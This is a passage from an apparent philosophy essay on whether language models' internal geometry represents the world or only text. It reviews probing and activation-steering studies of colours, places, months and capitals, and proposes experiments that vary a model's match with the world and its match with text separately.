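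The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies with what B wrote after similarly worded messages, such as "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to send. Given a coconut and a mango, it could not tell which one the word "coconut" names. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language, however much text it receives, cannot learn meaning, which they define as a relation between form and something outside language.

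Later language models have contradicted Bender and Koller's prediction about behaviour. In 2019 they described the bear to GPT-2 and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!", but within a few years language models were giving sensible advice about bears. Their argument about what words refer to does not depend on models giving bad advice, though. They accept that the octopus learns which words are used alike, but deny that this likeness connects any of the words to the world. This is close to Newman's point that a pattern of relations does not determine which objects it relates.

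Williams cites the computer scientist Anders Søgaard as answering the octopus argument with structural correspondence. Søgaard thinks the pattern may be enough. He imagines a radio with a single-pixel camera. The radio learns from talk programmes which colour words occur in similar contexts. If "violet" and "purple" end up close together and "yellow" far from both, as the colours do in the camera's readings, the radio could then look for the best match between the two patterns, and so learn which word goes with which colour without anyone pointing. This would fail if the colours were too evenly spaced, as with the fox's ring of seven states, which can be matched to the days of the week in 14 ways. But colour words are spaced irregularly, so one match should be better than the rest.

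Søgaard also aligned a text model with an image model. For about two-thirds of the test images, the right word was among the 100 nearest of 79,059 candidates. However, he used some labelled pairs of images and words to find the alignment, and the octopus has no such pairs. The imaginary radio also needs its camera, because without it the radio would have only one pattern and nothing to fit it to. His argument therefore shows that someone with access to both patterns could work out what the words refer to, but not that the octopus's states refer to anything before someone does so. The argument also depends on the empirical claim that patterns learned from text have the same shape as the things the text is about.

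### Colour words

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev, Søgaard and colleagues (2021) tested this claim on three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They took the 18 most common colour names from an earlier study in which 51 people had named each of 330 colour chips. They located each name in CIELAB, a colour space with dimensions for lightness, red to green, and blue to yellow, where the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. They then recorded each model's activity for the colour words in simple sentences, such as one stating that a skirt is red.

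They first compared tables of similarities, using the method that Kriegeskorte and colleagues had introduced. The best layers of BERT and ELECTRA had rank correlations of 0.24 and 0.23 with the colour space. On the measure they used, a correlation of 0.24 means that the two rankings agree on about 62 per cent of comparisons. The match is modest, but it disappeared when they shuffled the colours.

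They also looked for a linear formula that would predict each chip's colour from the model's activity. The share of variation it explained was about 0.75 higher than when they shuffled the colours. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a formula could succeed even if the vectors for the colour names were arbitrary. They gave each chip the average of the vectors for the names people had used for it. With 18 names and about a thousand dimensions, a linear formula can map each name's vector to any colour. It will then predict the chips' colours fairly well because people give similar chips similar names.

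Simple word counts did nearly as well as the language models. Counts of the words found within three words of each colour term had a rank correlation of 0.17 with the colour space, and an older kind of word vector reached 0.23. The fit was worse for colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", and better for those that describe many different things. In a preliminary test, two models trained on pictures or video as well as text gave much the same results. Ordinary usage therefore seems to reflect part of the shape of colour space. Abdou and colleagues point out that people blind from birth also know a good deal about which colours are alike.

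### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used far more data. They fed the names of places, people, works and events to pretrained language models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families. They recorded the activations in each layer at the end of each name and fitted a linear probe to them, which is a weighted sum of activations that predicts some quantity, such as latitude. They fitted the weights on some of the names and tested them on others.

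The table gives the results for the largest model, which has 70 billion adjustable parameters. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

| Names | What the probe predicts | Number of names | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | Latitude and longitude | 39,585 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | Latitude and longitude | 29,997 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | Latitude and longitude | 19,838 | 0.359 |
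| Historical figures | Year of death | 37,539 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | Release date | 31,321 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | Publication date | 28,389 | 0.746 |

Larger models generally did better, and more flexible probes barely improved on linear ones.

A probe could score well even if the model contained no map, as Gurnee and Tegmark explain. Suppose the model had only a separate feature for each country, such as "is in Peru". The probe could multiply each feature by that country's latitude and add up the results. It would then place every town near the middle of its country, using latitudes stored in the probe rather than in the model.

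To test this, they fitted probes with one country left out and checked where the probes placed it. They measured error as the share of places that the probe put closer to a town's true location than it put the town, so chance is 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when they left out the country. When they left out a borough of New York, the error rose from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not much better than guessing. For historical figures, the error hardly changed when they left out a whole century.

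The probes tended to place a missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own spatial layout, and that the probe learns to convert it into latitude and longitude. They accept that a hierarchy of regional features could also explain the results. Their finding also concerns a different relation from the one in the colour study. They found that places are in roughly the right order along certain directions in activation space, but not that overall distances between vectors match distances on the ground.

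### A match with usage

Williams notes that a correspondence between a language model and the world could be a coincidence, or a side effect of a correspondence with something else. Coincidence is not a serious possibility when the correspondence covers tens of thousands of places. But a model might rely on a match between its internal states and how people use words such as "turquoise" and "navy". Those states would then match the colours only because the word usage does.

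Gurnee and Tegmark mention earlier research that recovered the rough positions of a few hundred cities from statistics about which words occur together. They also cite a 2012 paper by Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh, which reports that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth. Middle-earth doesn't exist, so a system can extract a map from text even when the map is of a place that isn't real.

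### Why the months form a circle

In several language models, the vectors for the twelve months form a circle in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains this through word counts.

They start with how often two words appear within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words i and j together, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be the frequencies of the words on their own. Their measure of association is

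Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)).

Mᵢⱼ is 0 if the words occur together only as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they occur together three times as often. Word-embedding methods, which are much simpler than modern language models, give each word a vector. Some of the same researchers had shown that these methods set the vectors so that multiplying the matching entries of two words' vectors and adding the results gives a number close to Mᵢⱼ.

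The association Mᵢⱼ between two months depends almost entirely on the interval between them. For example, January and February are about as strongly associated as November and December. This regularity is called translation symmetry because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount leaves the association unchanged.

A made-up example with four seasons shows how this produces a circle. Suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (1, 0) for spring, (0, 1) for summer, (−1, 0) for autumn and (0, −1) for winter have exactly these values as their dot products. They lie on a circle in the order of the year, although the only input was a table of associations.

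Karkada and colleagues prove the general case. If associations depend only on the interval around a cycle, the vectors consist of waves. The coordinates of month number m include multiples of

cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12),

which trace a circle once a year, and of faster waves that go round two or more times a year. Because the association between months falls off smoothly as the interval grows, the slowest wave is the strongest. A plot of the two strongest dimensions therefore shows a circle.

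Historical years do not wrap around, so their vectors form an open curve. For American states, the strongest patterns vary slowly across the map. A linear probe can combine these patterns to recover latitude and longitude, which would explain much of what Gurnee and Tegmark found. Karkada and colleagues observed similar shapes in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

### Erasing the links between months

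Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes from phrases such as "between March and April". In the table of associations, they set the entry for every pair of months to 0, as if months occurred together only by chance. They describe this as removing every sentence that mentions two months, but they edited the table rather than the text.

If the vectors had enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table, they would reproduce these zeros too, and the circle would be lost. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, they can capture only the strongest patterns. The months still formed a circle in the right order. The products of their vectors also came close to the original associations, which the researchers had erased. (They left May out of this analysis because "may" is also a verb.)

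The missing information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more often with "August". The circle returned when the researchers used only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, but not when they used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead.

They trace this to a latent variable, a quantity that influences the data without appearing in it. Here it is the time of year, t. Each seasonal word i has a time tᵢ when people use it most, and its frequency at time t is

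P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is highest at 0 and averages to 0 over the year. If the time of year is the only thing that links the words, then averaging over the year makes the association between words i and j depend only on the interval between tᵢ and tⱼ. The symmetry then follows from the words' shared dependence on the season. This also explains why the circle is so robust. The edit changed at most 144 of the table's 625 million entries, while the season affects the entries for every seasonal word.

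### Chords and stars

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the theory to other symmetries. A symmetry group is a collection of rearrangements that can be combined and undone, such as the shifts that move every month forward by the same number of places. They prove that if a group's rearrangements leave the associations between words unchanged, the group determines which shapes the embeddings can contain, and the text determines only how prominent each shape is.

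One of their tests used 371 chorales by Bach, treating the 24 major and minor chords as words. The associations between chords stay roughly the same if every chord is moved up by the same interval, or if the chords are turned upside down, which exchanges major and minor. The theory predicts that the chords will form the circle of fifths, a traditional diagram of how closely keys are related. The prediction was almost exact, with an average cosine of 0.98 between the predicted and actual vectors, where 1 is a perfect match. Bach's chord sequences do not describe another domain arranged in a circle, so the same mathematics works whether or not the symbols are about anything.

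The other new case was the night sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had shown in *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) that a map of the sky can be decoded from most of the language models they studied, which have around 100 billion parameters. The median error for objects left out of the fitting was as low as 12 to 21 degrees. Storan and colleagues reasoned that if the association between two stars depends only on the angle between them, the stars' vectors should consist of spherical harmonics, the waves that fit on a sphere. The three slowest waves give a star's position on a globe, and faster ones add finer patterns. Storan and colleagues found these waves in the expected order in five of seven models.

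They then looked for the sky's layout in the text of books. Vectors built from four star guides, which total 131,000 words and other tokens, placed 39 objects roughly on the celestial sphere. The average cosine with the true positions was 0.55, compared with 0.22 when they shuffled the objects. For 188 objects in the language model Mistral Large 2, it was 0.92, compared with 0.12 when shuffled. A sample of Wikipedia 130 times as large as the guides showed no sign of the layout. Simulations suggested that 32 to 64 times as much text like the star guides would produce a match as good as the model's.

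However, Storan and colleagues chose these four books out of 24 because their word associations correlated with angles in the sky. The result shows that word associations in some text reflect the layout of the sky, but the models might instead have learned it from catalogues that list the stars' coordinates. The proofs apply to word embeddings, and experiments have yet to establish whether they extend to the activations of large language models.

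### What explains the text

This work makes a strong case that patterns in text explain the geometry. The geometry also follows the text where text and world differ. In the word embeddings, the curve of historical years has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. Gemma splits years into digits, so its activity is similar for 1735, 1835 and 1935. The strongest pattern in its vectors for American states separates names split into two tokens, such as "New York", from the rest.

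But something must explain why the text has these patterns, and for the months it is plausibly the seasons, which exist outside the text. "Ski" occurs with "December" because people in many countries ski when it snows. The Earth's orbit affects the weather, which affects what people do and write, and the model learns from what they write. Isaac's causal theory seems to allow such a process to induce a correspondence between model and world. Someone who takes this view can accept everything Karkada and colleagues found, because describing word counts does not show that a model represents only words, just as describing the optic nerve does not show that people see only their nerves.

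The erased table gives some support to this second reading. The circle survived because of words for things that happen at different times of year, so it did not depend on people's habit of reciting the months in order. The model's geometry can also be closer to the calendar than the raw word counts are. When the researchers gave Gemma the word "May" alone, the word's vector was out of place, but the distortion faded when they put it in a sentence about months.

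Even so, the latent variable could be the height of the sun, the temperature, the school year or people's talk about these, since they all follow the same yearly cycle. People in Australia ski in July, so a model that places "ski" near "December" has learned the year as people in the northern hemisphere describe it, which depends partly on the climate and partly on who writes. Karkada and colleagues make a stronger claim when they write that language models develop "a form of perceptual grounding". Their own method derives the circle of months from a table of word counts, which few people would call perceptually grounded.

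### Why the match alone cannot decide

If a model's structure matches the structure of text, and the structure of text matches the world, then the model's structure matches the world too. This follows automatically when both matches are perfect. When they are not, there is still a lower limit. Suppose the distances between a model's vectors have a correlation of r with distances derived from text, and those have a correlation of s with distances in the world. The correlation between model and world must then be at least

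rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)).

If r and s are both 0.95, this is about 0.81. Someone who thinks a model represents only text can therefore accept a finding that the model and a map have a correlation of 0.81.

Cases where text and world disagree can be read either way. Williams suggests that people may mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. If Sydney occupied the capital's place in a model's internal structure, the structure would match common usage better than the facts. But a defender of the world reading could call this a mistake about Australia, just as a map with a bridge in the wrong place can still be a map of Madison. If Canberra occupied that place instead, a defender of the text reading could point to a subtler pattern in text, such as the words that usually follow "the capital of Australia is". More examples would not end the dispute, because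 a text-only model learns about the world only through patterns in text.

A theory of content has to add something to the correspondence, such as its causal history or the way the model uses it. Williams imagines a language model continuing a text by someone who is bad at geography. The model might work out a country's true capital and then replace it with a likely mistake, or it might go straight from the wording to the mistake without using the facts about capitals. A model of either kind could write the same sentence and have a layer in which countries and capitals are neatly arranged. The two kinds would differ in whether later layers relied on that arrangement. A researcher could test this by changing the arrangement and seeing what the model wrote.

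## Testing whether a network uses its internal geometry

An intervention deliberately changes a network's internal activity to see how its output changes. Williams thinks interventions should answer two questions about a structural correspondence. The sensitivity question is whether later processing responds to the relation among the internal states. The success question is whether the system does better at its task when that relation matches the target more closely. With these questions, Williams applies Shea's conditions for exploitation to language models.

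### Why changing one state is not enough

Suppose two small networks answer questions such as "How many days is it from Monday to Thursday?", and both use the numbers 1 to 7 as their inner states for the days. One network subtracts the first day's state from the second's. The other looks up a stored answer for each pair of states. If someone replaces Monday's state with Tuesday's, both networks answer "two" instead of "three", so this experiment can't show which network uses the relation between the states. Adding 10 to all seven states distinguishes the two networks. The subtracting network still answers "three", because 14 − 11 is 3, but the other network has no stored answer for 11 and 14.

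Changing one state doesn't answer the success question either. The networks gave a wrong answer because they received the wrong day, which would have happened however well or badly the seven states matched the week. Williams makes a similar point about a 2022 study in which Kevin Meng and colleagues changed particular activations in a language model and traced the effects. The study showed that those activations matter, but it did not examine whether the relations between them matter too.

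A system's states can also have an order that the system doesn't use, like the order among the vervets' alarm calls. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) discusses a proposal that the brain keeps only the strongest signal when it processes colour. If the proposal is right, an area of the visual cortex could be laid out like colour space even though the next stage of processing doesn't use that layout.

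### One vector for many capitals

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) ran an early test of a relation in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, using GPT2-Medium, a small language model with 24 layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other words, and a feedforward step, which adds a vector to the model's current state. When they asked for the capital of Poland and decoded the state after each layer, the top word was "Poland" until layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on.

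They saved the vector that the feedforward step in layer 19 had added, and tested it on nonsense prompts that named other countries. These prompts, such as "table mug free China" repeated several times, contained no request for a capital. They replaced the feedforward steps in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector. On average, the capital rose from roughly tenth to third place among the model's predictions, and it came first in 21.3 per cent of cases. The vector had no real effect in about 37 per cent of cases, and occasionally it produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia.

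Where the method worked, it is good evidence that the model is sensitive to a relation. The same vector worked for both Poland and China, so the step from the model's state for Poland to its state for Warsaw must be roughly parallel to the step from China to Beijing. The replaced layers were the model's last six, so no later feedforward step could have looked up the capital. But the effect was weaker in a larger model, GPT-J, and Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations.

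Williams speculates that a model given France and Paris as an example might measure the step between them and apply it to Poland. The experiment shows that the model applies a step, but not that it measures one. It also doesn't show whether the model's success depends on how accurately countries and capitals are arranged, because the researchers never varied that accuracy.

### Pushing cities off the map

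Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tried to change the accuracy of an internal map. They trained probes to predict a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of two small models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then gave GPT-Neo the start of a sentence about which country a city is in, and changed the city's activations in layer 12 over 80 small steps, either to reduce the probe's error or to increase it.

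Moving the activations towards the true coordinates raised the model's accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving them away reduced it to almost zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model's accuracy was already close to its best, so better coordinates could hardly help.

The size of the changes may also explain part of the difference. Suppose the probe is linear, the researchers use its squared error, and each step changes the error by 5 per cent. Then 80 steps towards the truth would shrink the error to about 2 per cent of its original size (0.95⁸⁰), while 80 steps away would multiply it by about 50 (1.05⁸⁰). The activations would therefore move about 50 times as far in the harmful direction as in the helpful one, and a change that large might damage the model's answers for reasons unrelated to geography.

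A separate experiment controlled for this. The researchers trained a classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer, and found that random noise in an earlier layer did not affect its accuracy. When they moved Tokyo's activations towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and its scores for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not enough to change its answer. These changes are more informative than the loss of accuracy because the scores of neighbouring countries moved together, which a plain list of cities and countries would not explain. However, the scores came from a classifier the researchers had trained, not from the model's own words.

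Neither experiment separates geography from word use. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that the word vectors of places further east are closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the vectors of places further west are closer to those of the names of American universities. For single words, this closeness correlates with a place's coordinates at up to 0.45. Moving a city east in activation space might therefore also move it towards British usage, and either change could affect the answer. Williams points out that Chen and colleagues varied only the match with real locations, so they had no rival structure to compare it with.

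### Curves in activations and in outputs

The most thorough study of the sensitivity question so far is by Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, simple problems about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as finding the day four days after Monday. For each answer, they averaged the activations in layer 28 over the questions with that answer. They then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For weekdays, the curve is a loop.

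They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. When the right answer is Friday, the model gives Friday most of the probability and most of the rest to Thursday and Saturday. Outputs for neighbouring days therefore overlap, and the seven average outputs also form a loop. To measure the distance between two outputs, the researchers took the square root of each probability and calculated the Euclidean distance, up to a constant factor.

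They then moved the model's activations in 50 steps from the average for one answer to the average for another, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model favoured Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn. On straight routes, probability jumped between non-consecutive days, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single day.

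To measure how unusual the outputs were, they used the distance from an output p to the nearest point q on the output curve,

d(p, q) = −log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ),

and added it up along the route. Suppose the model normally gives the right day 80 per cent and each of its neighbours 10 per cent. An output split evenly between Tuesday and Friday is then about 0.46 from its normal output for either day, while an output identical to a normal one is at distance 0.

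| Task | Correlation with distances along the output curve: along the activation curve | Same: straight lines between activations | Total departure from normal outputs: curved route | Same: straight route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations of 0.99 and above are less impressive than they look, because the researchers used the known order of the days, letters and so on to fit their curves. If two curves visit the same points in the same order, distances along them tend to correlate even when the gaps differ. For example, if four points have gaps of 1, 1 and 1 on one curve and 1, 2 and 1 on the other, the distances between pairs of points still have a correlation of 0.94. Even if the states for the letters were scattered at random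 in a space of many dimensions, joining them alphabetically would give steps of similar length, so the distance along the curve would depend mainly on how many letters apart two points were. The 0.89 for straight lines between weekdays is harder to get by accident, because measuring it didn't require arranging the activations in a known order.

Steering along the curve has a similar weakness. The curve passes through the average activation for each day, so a route from Monday to Thursday includes states that normally lead to "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". A network that looked up each state in a list would also give those answers in order. The evidence of sensitivity comes from between the averages, where the outputs changed gradually from one day to the next.

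Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, which avoids part of this problem. They chose a route along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce those outputs. The activations they found lay closer to the activation curve than a straight line did. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, these activations scored 0.77 for weekdays (against 0.42 for the straight line), 0.78 for letters (against 0.23) and 0.47 for ages (against 0.24). The search covered only 32 of the 64 dimensions used to fit the curve, so it could not have found very different solutions outside them. Still, the two tests together make a good case that the later layers respond to where a state lies along the curve.

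### The same result without a world

These tests compare the model's altered outputs with its usual ones, whether or not the usual ones are correct. A model that had learned the days of the week in the wrong order could score just as well if its outputs followed the same wrong order. A match between a model's internal states and its behaviour therefore does not show that those states match the world in a way that explains the model's success.

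In one of the paper's own experiments, the researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long list of words produced by a random walk between neighbouring squares. The model's activations came to form a sheet with the grid's layout. Distances along this sheet correlated at 0.99 with distances along a similar sheet fitted to the outputs, and moving the activations along one side of the grid changed the predicted column but left the row almost unchanged. The grid had no counterpart outside the experiment and appeared in the model's input only as a pattern in a list of words. If steering works equally well there, its success with weekdays can't show that the model represents the days themselves as well as the words for them.

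Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study where the shared geometry comes from. They see the grid as evidence that a model's internal geometry constrains its behaviour even for a layout absent from its training data. This conclusion about the mechanism is reasonable and compatible with either view of the content.

They also tested a model that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. When they moved its activations along the curve for the car's position, the car moved smoothly up the hill in the predicted frames, while moving them in a straight line made the car blurred or ambiguous. Distances along the activation and output curves again had a correlation of 0.99, but the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities for each position from distances between the activations. Some agreement was therefore guaranteed, so the predicted frames are better evidence. The geometry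 of the activations also differs from the valley's, because the wall at one end and the goal at the other have neighbouring activations, although the car must cross the valley to get between them.

### Adding first and finding the month afterwards

A network can represent the months in a circle without using that circle to count months. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) investigates how the same Llama model works out which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in ordinary arithmetic, and later converts 14 into February, rather than moving six places round the circle.

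They showed this by copying internal activity between prompts. When they copied the relevant activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied activity the other way, the model often answered 14 and never gave a month. They also copied activity from questions about months that the model had answered wrongly. In 63 per cent of these tests, the copied activity led to the correct sum, so the model had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into the right month.

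The addition takes place in layer 18, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, and Wurgaft and colleagues steered the model in layer 28. Wurgaft and colleagues' circle is therefore part of how the model expresses its answer, and the sensitivity they found is in the last few layers. The model's mistakes fit this picture. For questions about intervals of up to a year, most mistakes occurred when the answer passed the end of the cycle, but a model that calculated by moving round a circle would have no special difficulty going from December to January.

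To answer the sensitivity question, one therefore has to specify which processing responds to which relation. The circle of months may help the model choose between neighbouring months as answers, while another structure, based on the number system, does the calculation.

### Beliefs about a list of numbers

An experiment with numbers comes closer to answering the success question, because the right answer is known exactly. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve, for example one with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely followed the same curve. The researchers call the internal state behind these probabilities a belief.

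The states for different averages formed one curved line, and those for different standard deviations formed another. When a list switched from an average of 300 to one of 700, the model's predictions quickly settled on the new average, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal (each number and each comma is one token).

The researchers then tried to move a belief from an average of 300 towards 700 without changing its spread. Moving it in a straight line made the predictions far too spread out by the time they centred on 500, while following the curve kept their standard deviation much closer to 100. Ignoring the geometry therefore produced the wrong distribution, not just an unusual one.

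This experiment still does not answer the success question. Sarfati and colleagues moved the model from one belief to another, but did not vary how well the whole set of beliefs matched the possible bell curves. They also made this comparison in the last layer, where little processing remains to respond to the change. Since the target is a pattern in the numbers in the text, the experiment can't separate a match with the world from a match with text.

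### Improving the match directly

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model more accurate by improving its geometry. They used Llama 3.1 8B and 1,074 questions about months, including some about intervals of several years. The original model answered 36.3 per cent correctly. Ordinary additional training, which corrected its answers, raised this to 71.9 per cent.

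In another version, they trained the model only to move its internal states for the starting month and the interval closer to ideal positions on the circles that Llama uses for ordinary arithmetic. On one of these circles, for example, 3 and 13 share a position because they have the same last digit. The model's accuracy rose to 73.3 per cent, even though they never corrected its answers.

The training evidently changed something besides the circles, and the model needed that change to improve. When the researchers copied only the improved positions on the circles into the original model, its accuracy was just 37.3 per cent. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most recovered most of the gain. The improvement is therefore not direct evidence that success depends on the quality of the match. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's causal test requires a change in the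 similarity alone, and copying only the circle positions, which comes closer to that, had almost no effect. The target was also an ideal layout of numbers, so the result does not distinguish between the calendar and the way people write about it.

### Two structures that come apart

We can't tell from an internal structure's effect on the output which of two related things the structure encodes. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, looked for shapes, such as helices, in how three language models encode the quantities involved in addition and multiplication. They then removed the directions that encode related quantities and checked whether the evidence for each shape became stronger. It became stronger in only 19 per cent of 1,330 cases, and they classed the shapes in the other 81 per cent as inherited from related quantities. The inherited shapes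 affected the models' output about as often as the others did.

The world and text are related in this way too, so Williams proposes an experiment that varies the model's match with each of them separately. It needs cases where they diverge, such as Sydney and Canberra, or Nigeria, whose capital is Abuja but which people may mention more often with Lagos. A researcher could adjust the states for countries and cities in one layer so that they fit the real pairs of countries and capitals better, and then make a separate adjustment that fits the common pairings in text. If h stands for all the original states, w for the change towards the world and t for an equally large change towards the text, the altered states are

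h + aw + bt,

where a and b set the strength of each change. The researcher would compare the effect of raising a with the effect of raising b. If the model relies on the match with real capitals, raising a should help more, and lowering a should do more harm. What counts as help depends on the model's task, which has to be settled separately.

For France the two changes would be nearly the same, because Paris is both the capital and its most mentioned city. If the pairings differed for only 20 of 200 countries, an average over all 200 would mostly reflect what the two structures share. The researcher should therefore look at those 20 separately, and change the steps between many countries and cities together rather than changing only Australia's state.

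The same design could work for maps. Guyana is in South America but uses British spelling, so a structure based on usage might place it further east than a structure based on distance. Moving the model's representations of Guyana and similar places towards their positions in one structure would then shift the model in a different direction from moving them towards their positions in the other. Chen and colleagues' changes did not have this effect.

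The experiment would also need random changes of the same size as a control, to show how much harm any disturbance does. The altered states should stay close to ones the model normally produces, because moving in a straight line through activation space led to strange outputs in the studies of weekdays and bell curves.

The hardest part may be choosing the structure that represents the text. Counting how often "Australia" appears near "Sydney" would be a weak alternative, because Karkada and colleagues found that the circle of months survived even when they erased the direct associations between months. Words such as "parliament" and "embassy" might link Australia to Canberra in the same indirect way. Even if the match with real capitals did better than a simple count of city names, a model might still be relying on these indirect associations, so the researcher would have to include them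 in the text structure before making the comparison.

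## What each account would attribute to a language model

Williams's proposed experiment compares how much two changes help a model, so somebody has to decide what counts as help, and that decision also affects what the model represents. Suppose a text-only model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". Just before it answers, it is in an internal state that leads to this word, as GPT2-Medium was in Merullo and colleagues' experiment. The state might represent the city, the word "Warsaw", or how likely people are to write that word next.

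Williams describes a case in which these possibilities lead to different results. Poland officially moves its capital to Kraków, but the news gets little attention and most people keep writing "Warsaw". Nobody retrains the model, so it keeps answering "Warsaw" too. It now fails if its task is to name the capital, but still succeeds if its task is to produce the likeliest next word. Nothing inside the model has changed, so anyone who thinks the answer has become wrong must explain why by something outside the model.

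### Similarity alone

Suppose a model has states for 200 countries and their 200 capitals, and the step from country to capital is the same for every pair. This structure is just a one-to-one pairing, which is very easy to match. There are 200! ways to match the model's pairs with the real ones, a number with 375 digits, and the same states match 200 locks and their keys equally well. If the distances between the states also matched the distances between the cities, nearly all of these alternatives would be ruled out. But the distances would not show whether the states represent the cities or their names, because any mapping from states to cities also gives a mapping from states to names.

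If similarity alone determined content, the model could never be wrong, and neither could the misprinted map of Madison. After the capital moved to Kraków, the model's states would still match last year's arrangement of capitals and what people write.

O'Brien would use the model's behaviour to choose a domain. Extending his view to this case is speculative, but it seems to favour words over cities, since a text-only model only produces text. Cities would be a candidate only if the relevant behaviour included what people do after reading the answer, such as booking a train to Warsaw.

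### The route from Warsaw to the weights

Isaac published his account before such models existed, so his view of them has to be inferred. The world could affect the model through what people write, as with the seasons and the circle of months. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) divides this route into stages: the documents people write, those documents converted into numbered tokens, the datasets developers build from them, and the model's weights, or connection strengths. Poland's choice of capital and the writers who know about it come before all of these.

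This route seems to preserve the relevant structure. If Kraków had been Poland's capital for the past century, people would have written that it was, and training would have linked the model's state for Poland to its state for Kraków. The same is true of other countries.

Williams doubts that a model's states could get their content by correlating with words that correlate with things. People often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This is a serious problem for a theory that relies on words and things occurring together. It matters less for Isaac's theory, because the relevant relation is between Poland and Warsaw, and people can report it from anywhere.

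It is harder to say which stage of the route the model represents. In vision, the best reason to choose the surface over the light was that experience followed the surface when the two differed. A language model would need to pass a similar test. Suppose that 5 per cent of sentences about capitals contain scattered mistakes. A model that gives the most common answer for each country will be more accurate than many of the documents it learned from, but its answers will match the most common usage just as well as they match the facts.

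Better evidence would come from a model that answered "Kraków" after reading ten thousand old sentences naming Warsaw as the capital and one dated government notice announcing the capital's move to Kraków. Its answer would follow the capital rather than the most common usage. As with Canberra, a defender of the text reading could still appeal to a subtler pattern, in which recent official notices outweigh older sentences.

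The model in Williams's example has received no such notice. A causal account would most naturally treat its state as an accurate record of an earlier Poland, like an old photograph. An error arises only when somebody uses this record to answer a question about Poland today, so the error depends on a target that the causal route does not supply.

### Learning about uranium from other people

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that such an indirect route can connect a model with the world. They start from a problem that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and looks up a word in a Chinese–Chinese dictionary finds only more Chinese words, and never learns what things the words refer to. They ask whether a language model's vectors also lack a connection to things. They call this connection referential grounding,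 and distinguish it from other things called grounding, such as links between words and sensory experience.

Most people have never encountered enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model is a further link in this chain of communication. The model depends on people for its connection with uranium, but most people also depend on others for theirs, and we don't conclude from this that their thoughts are only about words.

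Learning everything at second hand does not break the causal chain between a language model and the world, and this part of Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument needs only that chain. They accept that models differ substantially in this respect from people, who arguably understand testimony about uranium because they already know about metal, weight and illness from experience. The difference may well matter to whether a model understands what it writes. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard the causal requirement as the easy part of their argument, because causal links that carry information are everywhere. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) similarly concludes that if representing is a matter of carrying information, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world.

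### Who sets the task?

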